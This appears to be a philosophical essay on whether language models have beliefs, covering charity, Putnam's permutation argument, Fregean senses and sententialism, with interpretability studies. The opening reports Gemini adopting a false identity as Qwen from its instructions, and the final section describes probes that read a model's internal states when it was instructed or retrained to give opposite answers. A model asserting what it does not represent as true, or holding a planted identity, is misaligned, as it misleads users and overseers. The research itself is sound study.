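Charity is less useful when the prompt provides evidence for a false belief. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini, in its instructions, that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. The effect was different when they told it "Pretend you are Qwen". Smith and colleagues think the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about what it was. The contrast supports them, but Gemini might also have read the first prompt as an order to keep up an act and the second as an invitation to play. Charity doesn't help us choose between these readings, because it is reasonable for a model to believe what it is told about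 itself in its instructions. Saying that Gemini was "roleplaying" isn't enough either, because Dung and Thormann (2026) find that researchers use the word in many different and potentially contradictory ways.

### Why models may be harder to interpret than animals

We can assume that a dog wants food because, as Smith and colleagues point out, feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most of what animals want. We don't have a similar list for language models. They compare saying that a model wants to reduce its training error to saying that an animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness, which evolution favoured but animals don't think about.

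Anthropic's persona selection model describes a possible source of drives. On this view, a language model simulates a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the AI system behaves. If that is right, an interpreter can start by assuming that M wants what a helpful assistant would want. This assumption is weakest when a prompt gives M another character to play.

A chat model also does little besides talk, so an interpreter has few actions to check its answers against. Models that work as agents are easier to interpret, because they edit files, run programs and spend money. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) mentions an agent whose initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. If such an agent sends the guests to a café, we can infer that it believes the party is there. Goldstein and Levinstein worry that an agent's goals may not be its own desires, because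 they come from its user's instructions. But this makes the agent's beliefs easier to work out, because we know what its goals are.

Knowing all of a subject's desires would still leave the content of its beliefs somewhat indeterminate. The woman who left her keycard at home may be honest and want it back, but that may not settle how specific her belief is. This indeterminacy is much milder than being unable to tell a belief from its opposite.

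Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal. They suggest two replies. One is that each session produces a new agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the agent that plays chess with you today is not the one that wrote you a poem yesterday. The other is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

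The second reply makes the trade-off worse because it explains changing answers by separating the model's answers from its beliefs. Once an interpreter allows that separation, a "yes" is weaker evidence of belief. The first reply keeps answers and beliefs connected, but "M" must then name something that lasts for only one session.

### Swapping Twain for the Eiffel Tower

The trade-off argument takes for granted that M's thoughts are about Twain. The permutation argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous in 1981, challenges that as well. It starts with a permutation, a way of swapping objects in which each object's place goes to exactly one object. Call it π, and suppose that it exchanges Twain with the Eiffel Tower and leaves everything else alone. We then reinterpret M's words to match:

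| M's expression | Usual interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Mark Twain" | Twain | the Eiffel Tower |
| "the Eiffel Tower" | the Eiffel Tower | Twain |
| "was born in Missouri" | everyone born in Missouri | the same set, with the tower in place of Twain |
| "is made of iron" | everything made of iron | the same set, with Twain in place of the tower |

When M says "Mark Twain was born in Missouri", it is now talking about the tower. But the sentence is still true, because the tower has taken Twain's place in the set. In general, if a name usually stands for an object o and a predicate usually applies to a set S, then:

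π(o) is in π(S) if and only if o is in S

We reinterpret relations such as "wrote" in the same way, pair by pair. Words such as "not" and "every" still work as before, so all of M's sentences keep their truth values. If we have only those truth values, we can't tell whether M's sentences are about Twain or the tower.

If we make a suitable swap in every possible world, each sentence stays true in exactly the same worlds. So if contents are sets of worlds, M believes the same thing on both interpretations. The swap makes a difference only if M's belief has a part that stands for Twain, or if the report says that the belief is about him.

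A related argument does raise a problem for sets of worlds. We can swap w2 with w3 in the four-world example, leaving the actual world, w1, where it is. M's sentence "Twain was born in Missouri", which was true at w1 and w2, is now true at w1 and w3, the worlds where he was a riverboat pilot. M's sentence about riverboats is now true at w1 and w2, the worlds where he was born in Missouri. All of M's sentences keep their actual truth values, and the same sentences follow from one another as before. But M's belief worlds have changed from w1 and w2 to w1 and w3, so our report that M believes Twain was born in Missouri has gone from true to false.

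The principle of charity doesn't rule out either swap. Under that principle, we interpret M so that its beliefs are true and coherent, and both swaps leave them just as true and coherent as before.

Causal links block both. M's use of "Mark Twain" goes back through books and their authors to the man, and no similar chain connects it to the Eiffel Tower. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a photograph of one of two identical twins, which shows the twin who stood in front of the camera even though it looks just like the other one. They argue that the chain may run through text, since cats cause people to write about cats and this writing shapes a model's activations. Causal links also distinguish w2 from w3. M would still have learned to say that Twain was born in Missouri if he had been born there but had never worked on a riverboat, but not if he had been a pilot born in Tennessee.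 M's training history helps in the same way, because it includes these causal links.

Putnam objected that "cause" is just another word, which a permutation can also reinterpret. The usual answer is that an interpretation has to respect the causal links themselves, whatever the word "cause" means.

Lewis replied that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that have them really resemble one another, and that a correct interpretation favours the more natural properties. "Was born in Missouri" is more natural than a predicate that leaves out Twain and includes the Eiffel Tower, so this preference rules out the swap of individuals. It doesn't rule out the swap of worlds, because being a riverboat pilot is about as natural as being born in Missouri. But naturalness can exclude some interpretations that causal links leave open. For example, everything in M's history is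 compatible with "born in Missouri" applying to people born in Missouri before 2050 and people born in Tennessee after that. We reject this interpretation because the property is unnatural.

A form of charity that favors knowledge does better than the ordinary one. According to Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever rely on Timothy Williamson's principle that the correct interpretation is the one that gives the subject the most knowledge. M could learn where Twain was born by reading biographies of him, but it could not learn anything about the Eiffel Tower that way. The principle therefore rules out the swapped interpretation, which leaves M with true beliefs that aren't knowledge.

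The replies to the permutation argument work for M as well as for a person if causal links through text are good enough. The trade-off argument is a greater problem for models, because the replies to it depend on knowing what M wants and what evidence it has.

### Contents that English cannot express

A belief can also have a definite content that no English sentence expresses. Lewis wanted to record each of Karl's attitudes with a sentence of our language or Karl's, but Chalmers thinks we should allow for propositions that neither language can express. Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and finds a crucial factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high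 pressure. The system may have found a real category for which we have no word or description.

Cappelen and Dever imagine a system that keeps redesigning the way it draws maps until nothing in them works like a name or a predicate. They also suggest that GPT-3, if it meant anything by its English sentences, might have been expressing contents without truth conditions, such as constraints on probabilities.

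Eklund thinks the first example is less alien than it looks. He compares such categories to Nelson Goodman's invented predicate "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before a certain time, and to things that are blue and not observed before then. "Grue" still combines with a name to make a sentence that is true or false. Eklund reserves "alien" for languages that have a different structure, like that of the maps, or that lack truth conditions. He believes such languages are possible. He notes that a language without truth conditions needn't be very strange, since some philosophers already hold that parts of human language express attitudes instead of describing anything, though a language that described the world without truth conditions would be stranger.

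Suppose a model M has a category, "Missourish", that covers people born in Missouri and some who only grew up there. M believes that Twain was Missourish. In some of M's belief worlds, he was born in Tennessee and moved to Missouri as a baby, so "M believes that Twain was born in Missouri" is determinately false. But in all of them he lived in Missouri as a child, so by Hintikka's rule "M believes that Twain lived in Missouri as a child" is determinately true, even though it leaves out part of what M believes.

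Cappelen and Dever call this kind of approach bridging, which means finding contents of our own that overlap with or resemble the system's. Their alternative is integration, where we adopt a new word and let the system's use of it determine its meaning. We could then truly say that M believes Twain was Missourish, even if none of us could define the word. Neither method would make an ordinary report true if M's states had no truth conditions. "M believes that Twain was born in Missouri" would be determinately false, because no state of M's would have that content.

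Cappelen and Dever argue that radical interpretation can fail even when a system clearly has beliefs and desires, because we may have no categories that match its own. That seems less likely for M than for the system that studied the dying community. M learned "born in Missouri" from people who use the phrase with its ordinary English meaning, and training corrected M when its predictions differed too much from what they wrote. M's category could still differ from ours in cases that rarely come up in text. To find out, we might ask M about a baby born on a riverboat halfway between Missouri and Illinois.

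## Fregean semantics and names for the same thing

Even if the facts settle that M has a belief about where Twain, the man, was born, that leaves open whether M believes that Samuel Clemens was born in Missouri. For Frege, the answer depends on how M thinks of him. Frege held that a name in an ordinary sentence refers to its bearer and expresses a sense, but that after "believes that" it refers to the sense it usually expresses. The names "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" therefore refer to different things in our two reports about M, so swapping them can change whether a report is true, just as swapping "Twain" for "Dickens" can. On this view, what M believes is a thought, which is built entirely from senses.

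Many philosophers dislike the idea that a name changes what it refers to when it follows "believes that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a Fregean need not accept this idea, and borrows an example from Quine. "Giorgione was so-called because of his size" is true, but it becomes false if we replace "Giorgione" with the painter's other name, "Barbarelli". Both names refer to the painter, but "so-called" depends on which name comes before it. Similarly, "believes" could depend on a name's sense while the name still refers to its bearer.

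### Computing the report

Lederman turns this idea into exact rules. Every expression has two values wherever it occurs, a referent and a sense. Writing senses in capitals and t for the man himself:

- "Mark Twain" has the pair ⟨t, MARK TWAIN⟩.
- "Samuel Clemens" has the pair ⟨t, SAMUEL CLEMENS⟩.
- "was born in Missouri" has the pair ⟨f, BORN IN MISSOURI⟩, where f is a function that takes a person and gives the set of worlds in which that person was born in Missouri.

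To get the values of a whole sentence, we apply f to t and join the two senses with an operation written ⊕. "Mark Twain was born in Missouri" then has the pair:

⟨f(t), BORN IN MISSOURI ⊕ MARK TWAIN⟩

The sentence's referent, f(t), is its intension, the set of worlds where Twain was born in Missouri. Its sense is a structured thought. Frege himself took the referent of a sentence to be a truth value.

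The referent of "believes" is a function too, but it takes a thought and then a subject. It gives the worlds in which that subject stands in a certain relation, BEL, to that thought. Lederman's rule for combining expressions is to apply a function to the other expression's referent if the function accepts things of that kind, and otherwise to its sense. The function f accepts people, so we apply it to t. The function for "believes" accepts only thoughts. Since f(t) is a set of worlds, we have to use the sense of the complement clause instead. With M as the subject, the report is true if and only if:

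M BEL (BORN IN MISSOURI ⊕ MARK TWAIN)

The same steps for the other name give:

M BEL (BORN IN MISSOURI ⊕ SAMUEL CLEMENS)

The two complement clauses have the same referent, f(t), so swapping the names outside a belief report doesn't affect truth. But the clauses have different senses, so M can stand in BEL to one thought and not the other. If M knows that Twain was Clemens and has drawn the obvious conclusion, both reports are true.

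These rules don't explain what senses are or which thoughts M is related to. Lederman is deliberately neutral about senses, and everything in his system is consistent with taking the sense of a name to be the name itself. The semantics makes the report determinately true if M stands in BEL to the Twain thought on every admissible interpretation, but we need a metasemantics to determine whether M does.

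### Woodchucks and theorems

The problem also arises for common nouns. Lederman adapts a puzzle that the philosopher Benson Mates published in 1952. "Woodchuck" and "groundhog" are two words for the same species, but Barbara thinks that groundhogs are blind and that woodchucks can see. She recognises Alonzo, an animal in her neighbourhood, as a woodchuck, and thinks she has never seen a groundhog. "Barbara believes that Alonzo is a woodchuck" seems true, and "Barbara believes that Alonzo is a groundhog" seems false. Treating propositions as structures made of objects and properties doesn't explain this difference, because the two words express the same property and both reports would relate Barbara to the same structure. Lederman's rules distinguish the reports as long as the two words have different senses.

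The rules also avoid a consequence of Hintikka's rule, that everyone believes every necessary truth. A model that proves a new theorem need not have stood in BEL to the corresponding thought beforehand. "The model believed the theorem last week" can therefore be false, so the report is informative about the model.

A drawback of Fregean semantics is that hardly anything follows from a belief report. Suppose M believes that Twain was born in Missouri and piloted riverboats. The rules so far don't guarantee that M believes Twain was born in Missouri, because that is a different thought. A Fregean can add the principle that anyone who believes a conjunction believes both parts, but this is a claim about believers, and we would have to check that it holds for M.

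### Could the names contribute only their bearers?

Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia calls Naive Russellians, reject the intuition that Frege set out to explain. They hold that a name contributes only its bearer to a report, so M believes that Samuel Clemens was born in Missouri if it believes that Mark Twain was. On their view, the Clemens report is true but misleading, because it suggests that M would accept the sentence in those words. Similarly, if John never drinks, "John is sober today" is true but suggests that he is usually drunk.

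M's denial of the Clemens sentence doesn't refute this view. A Naive Russellian says that M believes the proposition in one way and rejects it in another, so the rejection doesn't show that M lacks the belief. Similarly, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Sally may have walked to school even if she didn't walk there naked. M also doesn't have to be irrational, because irrationality requires believing a proposition and its negation in the same way.

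If the view is correct, the Clemens report is as determinate as the Twain report, and tests that swap names are no evidence about its truth value. But people use belief reports to predict what a subject will do. A user who hears that M believes Clemens was born in Missouri will expect M to say yes when asked whether he was, and M will say no. The view also gives strange results when both names occur in one clause. If M thinks they are two people and rates Twain as the better writer, then M believes that Mark Twain wrote better than Samuel Clemens. On this view, we can replace the second name with the first, so M also believes that Mark Twain wrote better than Mark Twain. Naive Russellians accept reports like this but deny that they mean the subject thinks someone wrote better than himself.

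### Senses as ways the world might turn out

We may be able to distinguish the names and still treat contents as intensions. Chalmers, in *The Components of Content* (2002), does this with a different set of possibilities. Ordinarily we take the facts about the actual world as fixed and ask what would have been true if things had gone differently. Since Twain is Clemens, both names then pick out the same man in every possibility. Chalmers instead asks what we should conclude if the world turns out to be a certain way. He calls these possibilities scenarios, and he calls the function from scenarios to an expression's extensions its epistemic intension.

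Consider two scenarios. For someone who knew nothing about American literature, either could turn out to be how things are:

| | "Mark Twain" picks out | "Samuel Clemens" picks out | "Mark Twain was born in Missouri" | "Samuel Clemens was born in Missouri" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1: the pilot Clemens, born in Missouri, wrote the books | Clemens | Clemens | true | true |
| s2: a neighbour born in Missouri wrote the books under the name "Twain", and the pilot Clemens was born in Tennessee | the neighbour | Clemens | true | false |

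Suppose M takes s2 to be how things are. If we apply Hintikka's rule to scenarios, M believes that Mark Twain was born in Missouri but not that Samuel Clemens was. The ordinary intensions give a different result. If we treat s2 as a way things could have gone, "Mark Twain" still refers to Clemens, who never wrote the books there, and the Twain sentence is false.

An epistemic intension need not match any description that a subject could give. Someone can sort cases of knowledge from cases of lucky guessing without being able to define "knowledge". Chalmers argues that names such as "Gödel" work similarly. Given enough information about a scenario, we can work out who the name refers to, and the answer may depend on a causal chain leading back to the man. So the account is compatible with M's name "Mark Twain" referring to Twain because of a chain running through books.

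But the problem of logical omniscience returns. Chalmers counts a thought as true in every scenario if reasoning alone could conclusively establish it, however long that took. The thought that pi is irrational is therefore true in every scenario, and so is the theorem that was unproved last week. If M's belief were just a set of scenarios, M would already have believed the theorem. We can avoid this by building a thought from the epistemic intensions of its words, so that two thoughts can have different parts even if both are true in every scenario. Chalmers's *Propositions and Attitude Ascriptions* (2011) presents a Fregean account of belief reports.

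How finely should we divide contents? Tancredi and Sharvit (2022), in *Belief or consequences*, describe a pupil, Mary, who writes on a test that 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 and that 1 + 4 = 7. A teacher could truly report that Mary believes 2 + 2 = 5, and also that she believes 2 + 2 = 7, though she wrote neither equation. We can't derive either report from her answers using Lederman's rules for simple reports, since "1 + 4", "5" and "7" presumably have different senses. If we build contents from ordinary intensions, we can replace "1 + 4" with "5", which has the same intension. This gives the first report but not the second.

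Tancredi and Sharvit propose that a report is true if the person judging it can infer the complement clause from the subject's beliefs, with help from the judge's own. The teacher accepts for the sake of argument that 2 + 2 = 1 + 4, adds her own knowledge that 1 + 4 = 5, and infers that 2 + 2 = 5. Using both of Mary's answers, she infers that 2 + 2 = 7. The proposal works well for a model that makes an arithmetical mistake. It may also explain why people sometimes swap names in reports without hesitating. A user who knows that Twain was Clemens can infer from M's belief about Twain that Clemens was born in Missouri, and may report that M believes it. That report is partly about what the user knows, and it doesn't predict how M will answer a question about Clemens.

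### Letting the context supply the way of thinking

Contextualists agree with Naive Russellians about what M believes and with Frege about which reports are true. In Mark Crimmins and John Perry's 1989 version, "M believes that Mark Twain was born in Missouri" tacitly refers to a way of thinking of Twain. M believes the proposition in a "Mark Twain" way but not in a "Samuel Clemens" way. Our words usually indicate which way we mean, so the Twain report is true and the Clemens report is false.

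Stern's change to the possible-worlds rule makes this precise. The context and the words of the report determine a way of believing, and each way of believing has its own set of belief worlds. M can therefore have a "Mark Twain" way of believing on which the man was born in Missouri in every belief world, and a "Samuel Clemens" way on which he was born there in none, even though the complement clauses express the same set of worlds.

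Lederman objects that natural versions of contextualism fail when one clause contains both names. Compare:

1. M believes that Mark Twain was born in the same town as Samuel Clemens.
2. M believes that Mark Twain was born in the same town as Mark Twain.

If M thinks they are two people from different states, the first report seems false and the second true. A contextualist explains the difference between our original reports by saying that each name makes its own way of thinking relevant. The first report contains both names, so the context has to allow both ways of thinking at once. On a version of contextualism that Lederman developed with Jeremy Goodman, a report is true if the subject accepts some inner sentence that the context allows and that has the same content as the complement clause. M accepts "Mark Twain was born in the same town as Mark Twain", which has the required content,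 so on this view the first report is true unless the context somehow excludes that sentence.

Stern can assign a separate way of believing to each whole clause, but this doesn't help with identities. "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens" is true in every possible world, so it is true in all of M's belief worlds, whichever way of believing the context selects. Stern accepts that his rule makes "The ancients believed that Hesperus is Phosphorus" true, although the ancients had not discovered that these were two names for Venus. He suggests that we are reluctant to say so because of what the sentence conveys, not what it means. On his rule, M also believes that Twain is Clemens, no matter how it answers. That is awkward, because if M gave different answers for the two names, we would want to know whether it had connected them.

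Contextualism also makes a report indeterminate if the speaker's purpose and words don't select a way of thinking, much as a report can fail to select a fragment. A confused speaker can even select two incompatible ways of thinking. Suppose a company offers M under two brand names, Aria and Bolt, and a user thinks they are different models. She believes that Aria recognises authors from photographs and that Bolt knows them only from text. She points to a photograph of Twain and says, "Aria believes that he was a writer", meaning that it thinks of him by his face. She says the same of Bolt, meaning that it thinks of him by his books. Both reports are about M and contain the same complement clause, but she intends the clause to match a different way of thinking in each.

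Cases like this are a problem for Mark Richard's contextualist theory, on which a belief report is true only if its complement clause represents one of the subject's thoughts in a way the context permits. No thought of M's can satisfy both of the user's requirements, so even "Aria believes that he is himself" is false on this theory. Richard replied that a report is true in such a context if it is true on every way of resolving the conflict. The test for determinacy uses the same method, but applies it to M instead of to the speaker's intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Michael Nelson objected that Richard's reply still makes some intuitively true reports false.

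### What would give M one sense and not another

By Frege's test, two names differ in sense if a statement that they name the same thing is informative. "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens" can be news to someone who uses both names competently, unlike "Mark Twain is Mark Twain". If M uses both names competently and doesn't take it as settled that they belong to one man, it has two senses for him.

The two names can differ in sense even when M knows that they refer to the same man, because M had to learn this from its training text and could not have worked it out by reflection. So M may be expressing two thoughts even if it gives the same answer under both names. Different answers alone don't show that M attaches different senses to the names, because M might have misread one of the questions.

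Determining *which* sense M has is harder. If MARK TWAIN were the sense of a description, that description could be "the author of *Huckleberry Finn*", "the humorist with the white suit" or one of many others that M has read, and the prompt affects which of them influence its answer. On Chalmers's account, we would describe scenarios to M and ask who Mark Twain is if they turn out to be correct. For s2, M may say that Twain is the neighbour when we ask in one way and that Twain is Clemens when we ask in another. If better reasoning wouldn't settle the question, several epistemic intensions may fit M equally well. But whether M stands in BEL to the thought that Twain was born in Missouri could be the same on all of them, and then the report would be determinate even though the sense was not.

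We also need to know how closely M's sense has to match the speaker's. Frege accepted that two people can attach different senses to "Aristotle", and the same must be true of "Mark Twain". A child may know him as the author of a book at school, while a historian knows him as a failed investor. If "Many people believe that Mark Twain was born in Missouri" required all of them to think of him exactly as the speaker does, it would almost never be true. The difficulty is more obvious with words such as "I", because a user can say "M believes that I live in Ohio" even though M doesn't think of her as "I".

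Fregeans can reply that M's sense only has to be suitably similar to the speaker's. Suitable similarity has to require more than thinking of the same man, or the Clemens report would be true too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the right middle ground will probably be hard to find. A natural requirement is that M thinks of Twain in a way connected to the name "Mark Twain". This leaves borderline cases, but no more than reports about people do.

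### Pierre in two languages

In 1979 Kripke described a Frenchman, Pierre, who has heard wonderful things about a city called "Londres" and says, "Londres est jolie." He later moves to a dreary district of London, picks up English from his neighbours without translating it into French, and never realises that this city is Londres. He now says, "London is not pretty", but hasn't withdrawn what he said in French. If we translate his French into English, we have to report that Pierre believes London is pretty, but going by his English, we have to report that he believes London is not pretty.

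Frege's ban on swapping names doesn't prevent the contradiction, because nobody has swapped "London" for another English name. A Fregean can say that Pierre has two senses for one city, but we still have to decide which of them the single name "London" in the English report must match. Kripke made the same point with one language and one name. Peter has heard of a pianist called Paderewski and a politician called Paderewski, and doesn't know that they are the same man. So the words alone don't always indicate the sense. Balaguer (2005), in *Indexical propositions and de re belief ascriptions*, argues that a Fregean view can solve both puzzles.

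A multilingual model M could easily answer in French that Twain was born in Missouri and in English that he was born in Tennessee. Unlike Pierre, M can probably translate both sentences correctly and would say that they are about the same man. Pierre could not discover his mistake by thinking harder, because he doesn't know that Londres is London, whereas M has the corresponding information and has failed to use it. Positing two senses therefore explains Pierre's answers much better than M's.

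### Tests that change the name

This difference between M and Pierre suggests a way to interpret experiments in which a model gives different answers under different names. We should also ask the model whether the names belong to the same person, and repeat the original questions with small changes in wording. Suppose M always says that Mark Twain was born in Missouri. Its other answers could then fit any of these patterns:

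| What M does | Likely explanation | "M believes that Samuel Clemens was born in Missouri", on the opaque reading |
|---|---|---|
| says that Twain and Clemens are two men, and steadily denies that Clemens was born in Missouri | two senses that M has not connected | false |
| shows no knowledge of who Clemens was | missing knowledge | false |
| says that Twain is Clemens, but steadily denies that Clemens was born in Missouri | M fails to use what it knows | depends on which circumstances the speaker has in mind |
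| changes its answer about Clemens whenever the wording changes slightly | no stable belief about Clemens's birthplace | false, or indeterminate |

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models the same factual questions using different names for the subject. It counted a pair of answers as consistent if both were right or both were wrong. Every class of model, including strong proprietary ones, gave some inconsistent pairs. Changes in punctuation, capital letters or accents made the least difference. Alternative names and abbreviations made much more, and common errors such as misspellings generally came in between.

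The results for misspellings count against treating every inconsistent pair as a case of two senses. A misspelt name isn't another way of thinking about its bearer, yet it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Other inconsistent pairs may involve a change of subject. "JFK" can mean a president or an airport, and a model that picks the wrong one hasn't contradicted itself. The study also found that longer names tended to give more consistent answers, possibly because some of them contain words that help the model find the fact. That fits the idea that a model can have information it produces only in response to some wordings.

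On the other hand, the high consistency across minor spelling changes counts against the idea that models have no stable content at all. It isn't conclusive, because the measure treats two wrong answers as consistent even when they differ. For example, M would count as consistent if it said that Twain was born in Ohio and Clemens in Tennessee. To find out what a model believes, we need to compare the answers themselves.

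In 2023 Jirui Qi, Raquel Fernández and Arianna Bisazza compared how multilingual models ranked possible answers to the same questions in different languages. Larger models generally got more facts right but were no more consistent across languages. That looks like a machine version of Pierre. But such tests often slot names into translated templates, which can produce ungrammatical questions. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) compared templates with questions translated as whole sentences. Models retrieved facts best from machine-translated sentences, next best from ChatGPT's translations and worst from the templates. Differences in how the versions named the subject had no significant effect, and the question's fluency mattered more.

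The 2025 result is compatible with the finding that using a different name for the same thing can change a model's answer, because an average can stay the same while some answers go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The result does show that a gap between two languages may be due to bad grammar in one of the questions, in which case the gap is weak evidence about what the model believes.

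The "reversal curse", which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023, is a different kind of failure, because the names stay the same and only their order changes. They trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", and the models could not then say who had composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent's name it could name the famous child only 33 per cent of the time.

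Two senses for one person can't explain this, because both questions use the same names for Cruise and his mother. The models' reasoning wasn't at fault either, since they could reverse a statement in the prompt. Chalmers distinguishes currently active beliefs, which would be in a model's activations, from standing beliefs, which would be in its weights. In those terms, GPT-4 had a standing belief about Cruise's mother that her name often failed to activate. Similarly, people can know a word but have trouble recalling it from its last letters. "GPT-4 believes that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" can therefore be true even if GPT-4 doesn't recall him from her name alone. A report that it knows who Pfeiffer's son is would be much more doubtful.

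Researchers can also change a fact in a model's weights and see which answers change with it. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The new fact carried over to differently worded questions about the tower, but edits of this kind didn't change which landmark a model named when asked about the city. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza inserted a few new facts in English, and these carried over only to languages in which the model's answers already agreed closely with its English ones.

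An edited model that gives the tower's location as Rome in English and Paris in another language resembles Pierre, but the editing may be the cause. If a model stores a fact in several places and researchers change only one, they create a conflict that ordinary training might never have produced. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence about the senses the model had before the edit, and better evidence that it stores the fact separately for different wordings. Separate copies can still have the same content, just as a person can write one address in two notebooks and later correct only one of them.

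## Sentence-based semantics and models without sentence-like states

If the sense of "Mark Twain" is the name itself, as Lederman's rules allow, then what M believes is a sentence. Sententialism is the view that attitude verbs relate subjects to sentences, or to inner states that translate sentences. Its two forms place very different requirements on a language model.

On the first form, "x believes that S" means that x would assent to a salient translation of S. For example, Plato believed that Hesperus was bright if he would have said yes to the Greek version of "Hesperus was bright". On the second form, which Lederman credits to Hartry Field, x must have an inner sentence, a mental representation with the structure of a sentence, that translates S and is in x's "belief box". An inner sentence is in this metaphorical box if it functions as a belief, such as by guiding action and supplying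 premises for reasoning.

### Assent and its limits

The assent form makes the Twain report true and the Clemens report false, as most people would expect. It also implies that a chatbot that would have called a theorem false last week did not believe it then. These results don't depend on what is inside M, so a machine that looked up every answer in an enormous table would have the same beliefs as M if it gave the same answers.

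But a belief report can be true of someone who would not assent to the sentence in it. McKinsey describes a scruffy philosopher, Larry, who is waiting to check in at a conference hotel when the desk clerk shouts to a guard to throw the bum out. A friend can truly say, "The desk clerk believes that Larry is a street person." The clerk does not know the man's name, and would not assent to "Larry is a street person". A sententialist could say that the salient translation here is "That man is a street person", but then "translation" covers much more than it usually does.

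Subjects can also assent to what they don't believe, as M may when it plays a Missouri tour guide. The inner form allows for this, because a liar's belief box can contain one sentence while the liar says another. But unlike the assent form, the inner form requires M to have sentence-like states.

### What makes a state sentence-like

A machine could contain a panel of lights, one for each possible fact. Light 17 is on if Twain was born in Missouri, light 18 if he was born in Tennessee, and light 19 if Dickens was born in Missouri. The panel records facts, but its lights aren't sentences, because lights 17 and 18 have no part in common that stands for Twain.

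A sentence-like state needs separable parts that the system can recombine, so that a part that stands for Missouri can also occur in a state about Dickens. The state must also distinguish the roles of its parts, because "Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann" have the same parts, but one can be true while the other is false.

Defenders of a "language of thought" argue that human thinking has this structure. The standard evidence, which Millière and Buckner give, is that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used such abilities to argue that neural networks either fail to explain them or explain them by implementing an ordinary symbol system. In the second case, the network would have the inner sentences that a sententialist needs.

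There is fairly good evidence that a commercial model has separable parts. Chalmers discusses work on Claude 3 Sonnet that used a sparse auto-encoder, a second network that redescribes a model's activations as a short list of active features. The largest version had 34 million features, and just under half seemed interpretable. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept producing text about the bridge. But a list of active features doesn't show how they fit together. As Chalmers points out, a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Probes that sort whole statements into true and false don't show this either, because they treat each statement as a single item.

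### How models connect names with facts

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how a model keeps track of which things go together. They gave LLaMA-30b passages saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked where each person lives. Their hypothesis was that the model adds a tag to its representation of each name and country:

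- at "Alice": vector for Alice + n1; at "France": vector for France + c1
- at "Bob": vector for Bob + n2; at "Thailand": vector for Thailand + c2

The model then answers a question about Alice by finding the country whose tag pairs with hers. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between c1 and c2, used it to swap the countries' tags, and left everything else unchanged. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok. Accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent, and swapping the names' tags had the same effect. When they swapped both, so that the changes cancelled out, accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Using random vectors of the same size instead made almost no difference.

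These swaps worked better in larger models. Tags from a task about coloured shapes also worked fairly well in passages about three people and their countries, giving 71 per cent accuracy when chance was 33. But Feng and Steinhardt found another task in which the model used a different mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) covers ten tasks and nine models with up to 72 billion weights. The models found an item partly by its position in the passage, partly by the word paired with it, and partly by a pointer to the item itself. Position worked well near the beginning and end of a passage but was unreliable in the middle.

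An item can be sentence-like even if the model retrieves it in several ways, just as people can find a line in a notebook by its position or by a word in it. But a mixture of methods makes it less likely that one neat system of tags is the model's whole grammar.

### Reading propositions off activations

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used tags of this kind to extract whole propositions from Tulu-2-13b. Each passage gave a country, an occupation and a favourite food for each of two people. Separate probes detected names, countries, occupations and foods. The researchers then matched each country, occupation and food with the name whose activation was most similar to its own, comparing activations only along 50 directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, that carry information about binding.

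This small world has 131 names and other items, which can combine into 4,260 facts. The method only needs to detect the 131 items and work out which go together, whereas a panel of lights would need one light for each fact.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences and then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. In some tests they put "Always answer the opposite" before the passage, and in another they first retrained the model to answer wrongly in Spanish. The table compares the probes with asking the model directly. "Overlap" is the number of facts on both the probe's list and the correct list, divided by the number of facts on at least one of them.

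| Passages | Model's answers: all six facts right | Probes: all six facts right | Probes: average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| templates | 100% | 97% | 0.99 |
| short stories | 93% | 55% | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 40% | 26% | 0.78 |
| templates, told to answer the opposite | 7% | 98% | 0.99 |
| short stories, told to answer the opposite | 4% | 55% | 0.90 |
| Spanish, told to answer the opposite | 6% | 24% | 0.76 |
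| Spanish, after retraining | 0% | 9% | 0.68 |

When Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 directions with random ones, the probes never recovered all six facts, even in the templates, so detecting the right words was not enough to recover them.

The two forms of sententialism differ on whether the model that has been told to answer the opposite believes that Greg is a nurse. On the assent form, it doesn't if it says that he isn't. On the inner form, it may believe that he is and say something else. The probe results favour the second description, but they show only that the model represents what the passage says, and a reader can represent what a novel says without believing it.

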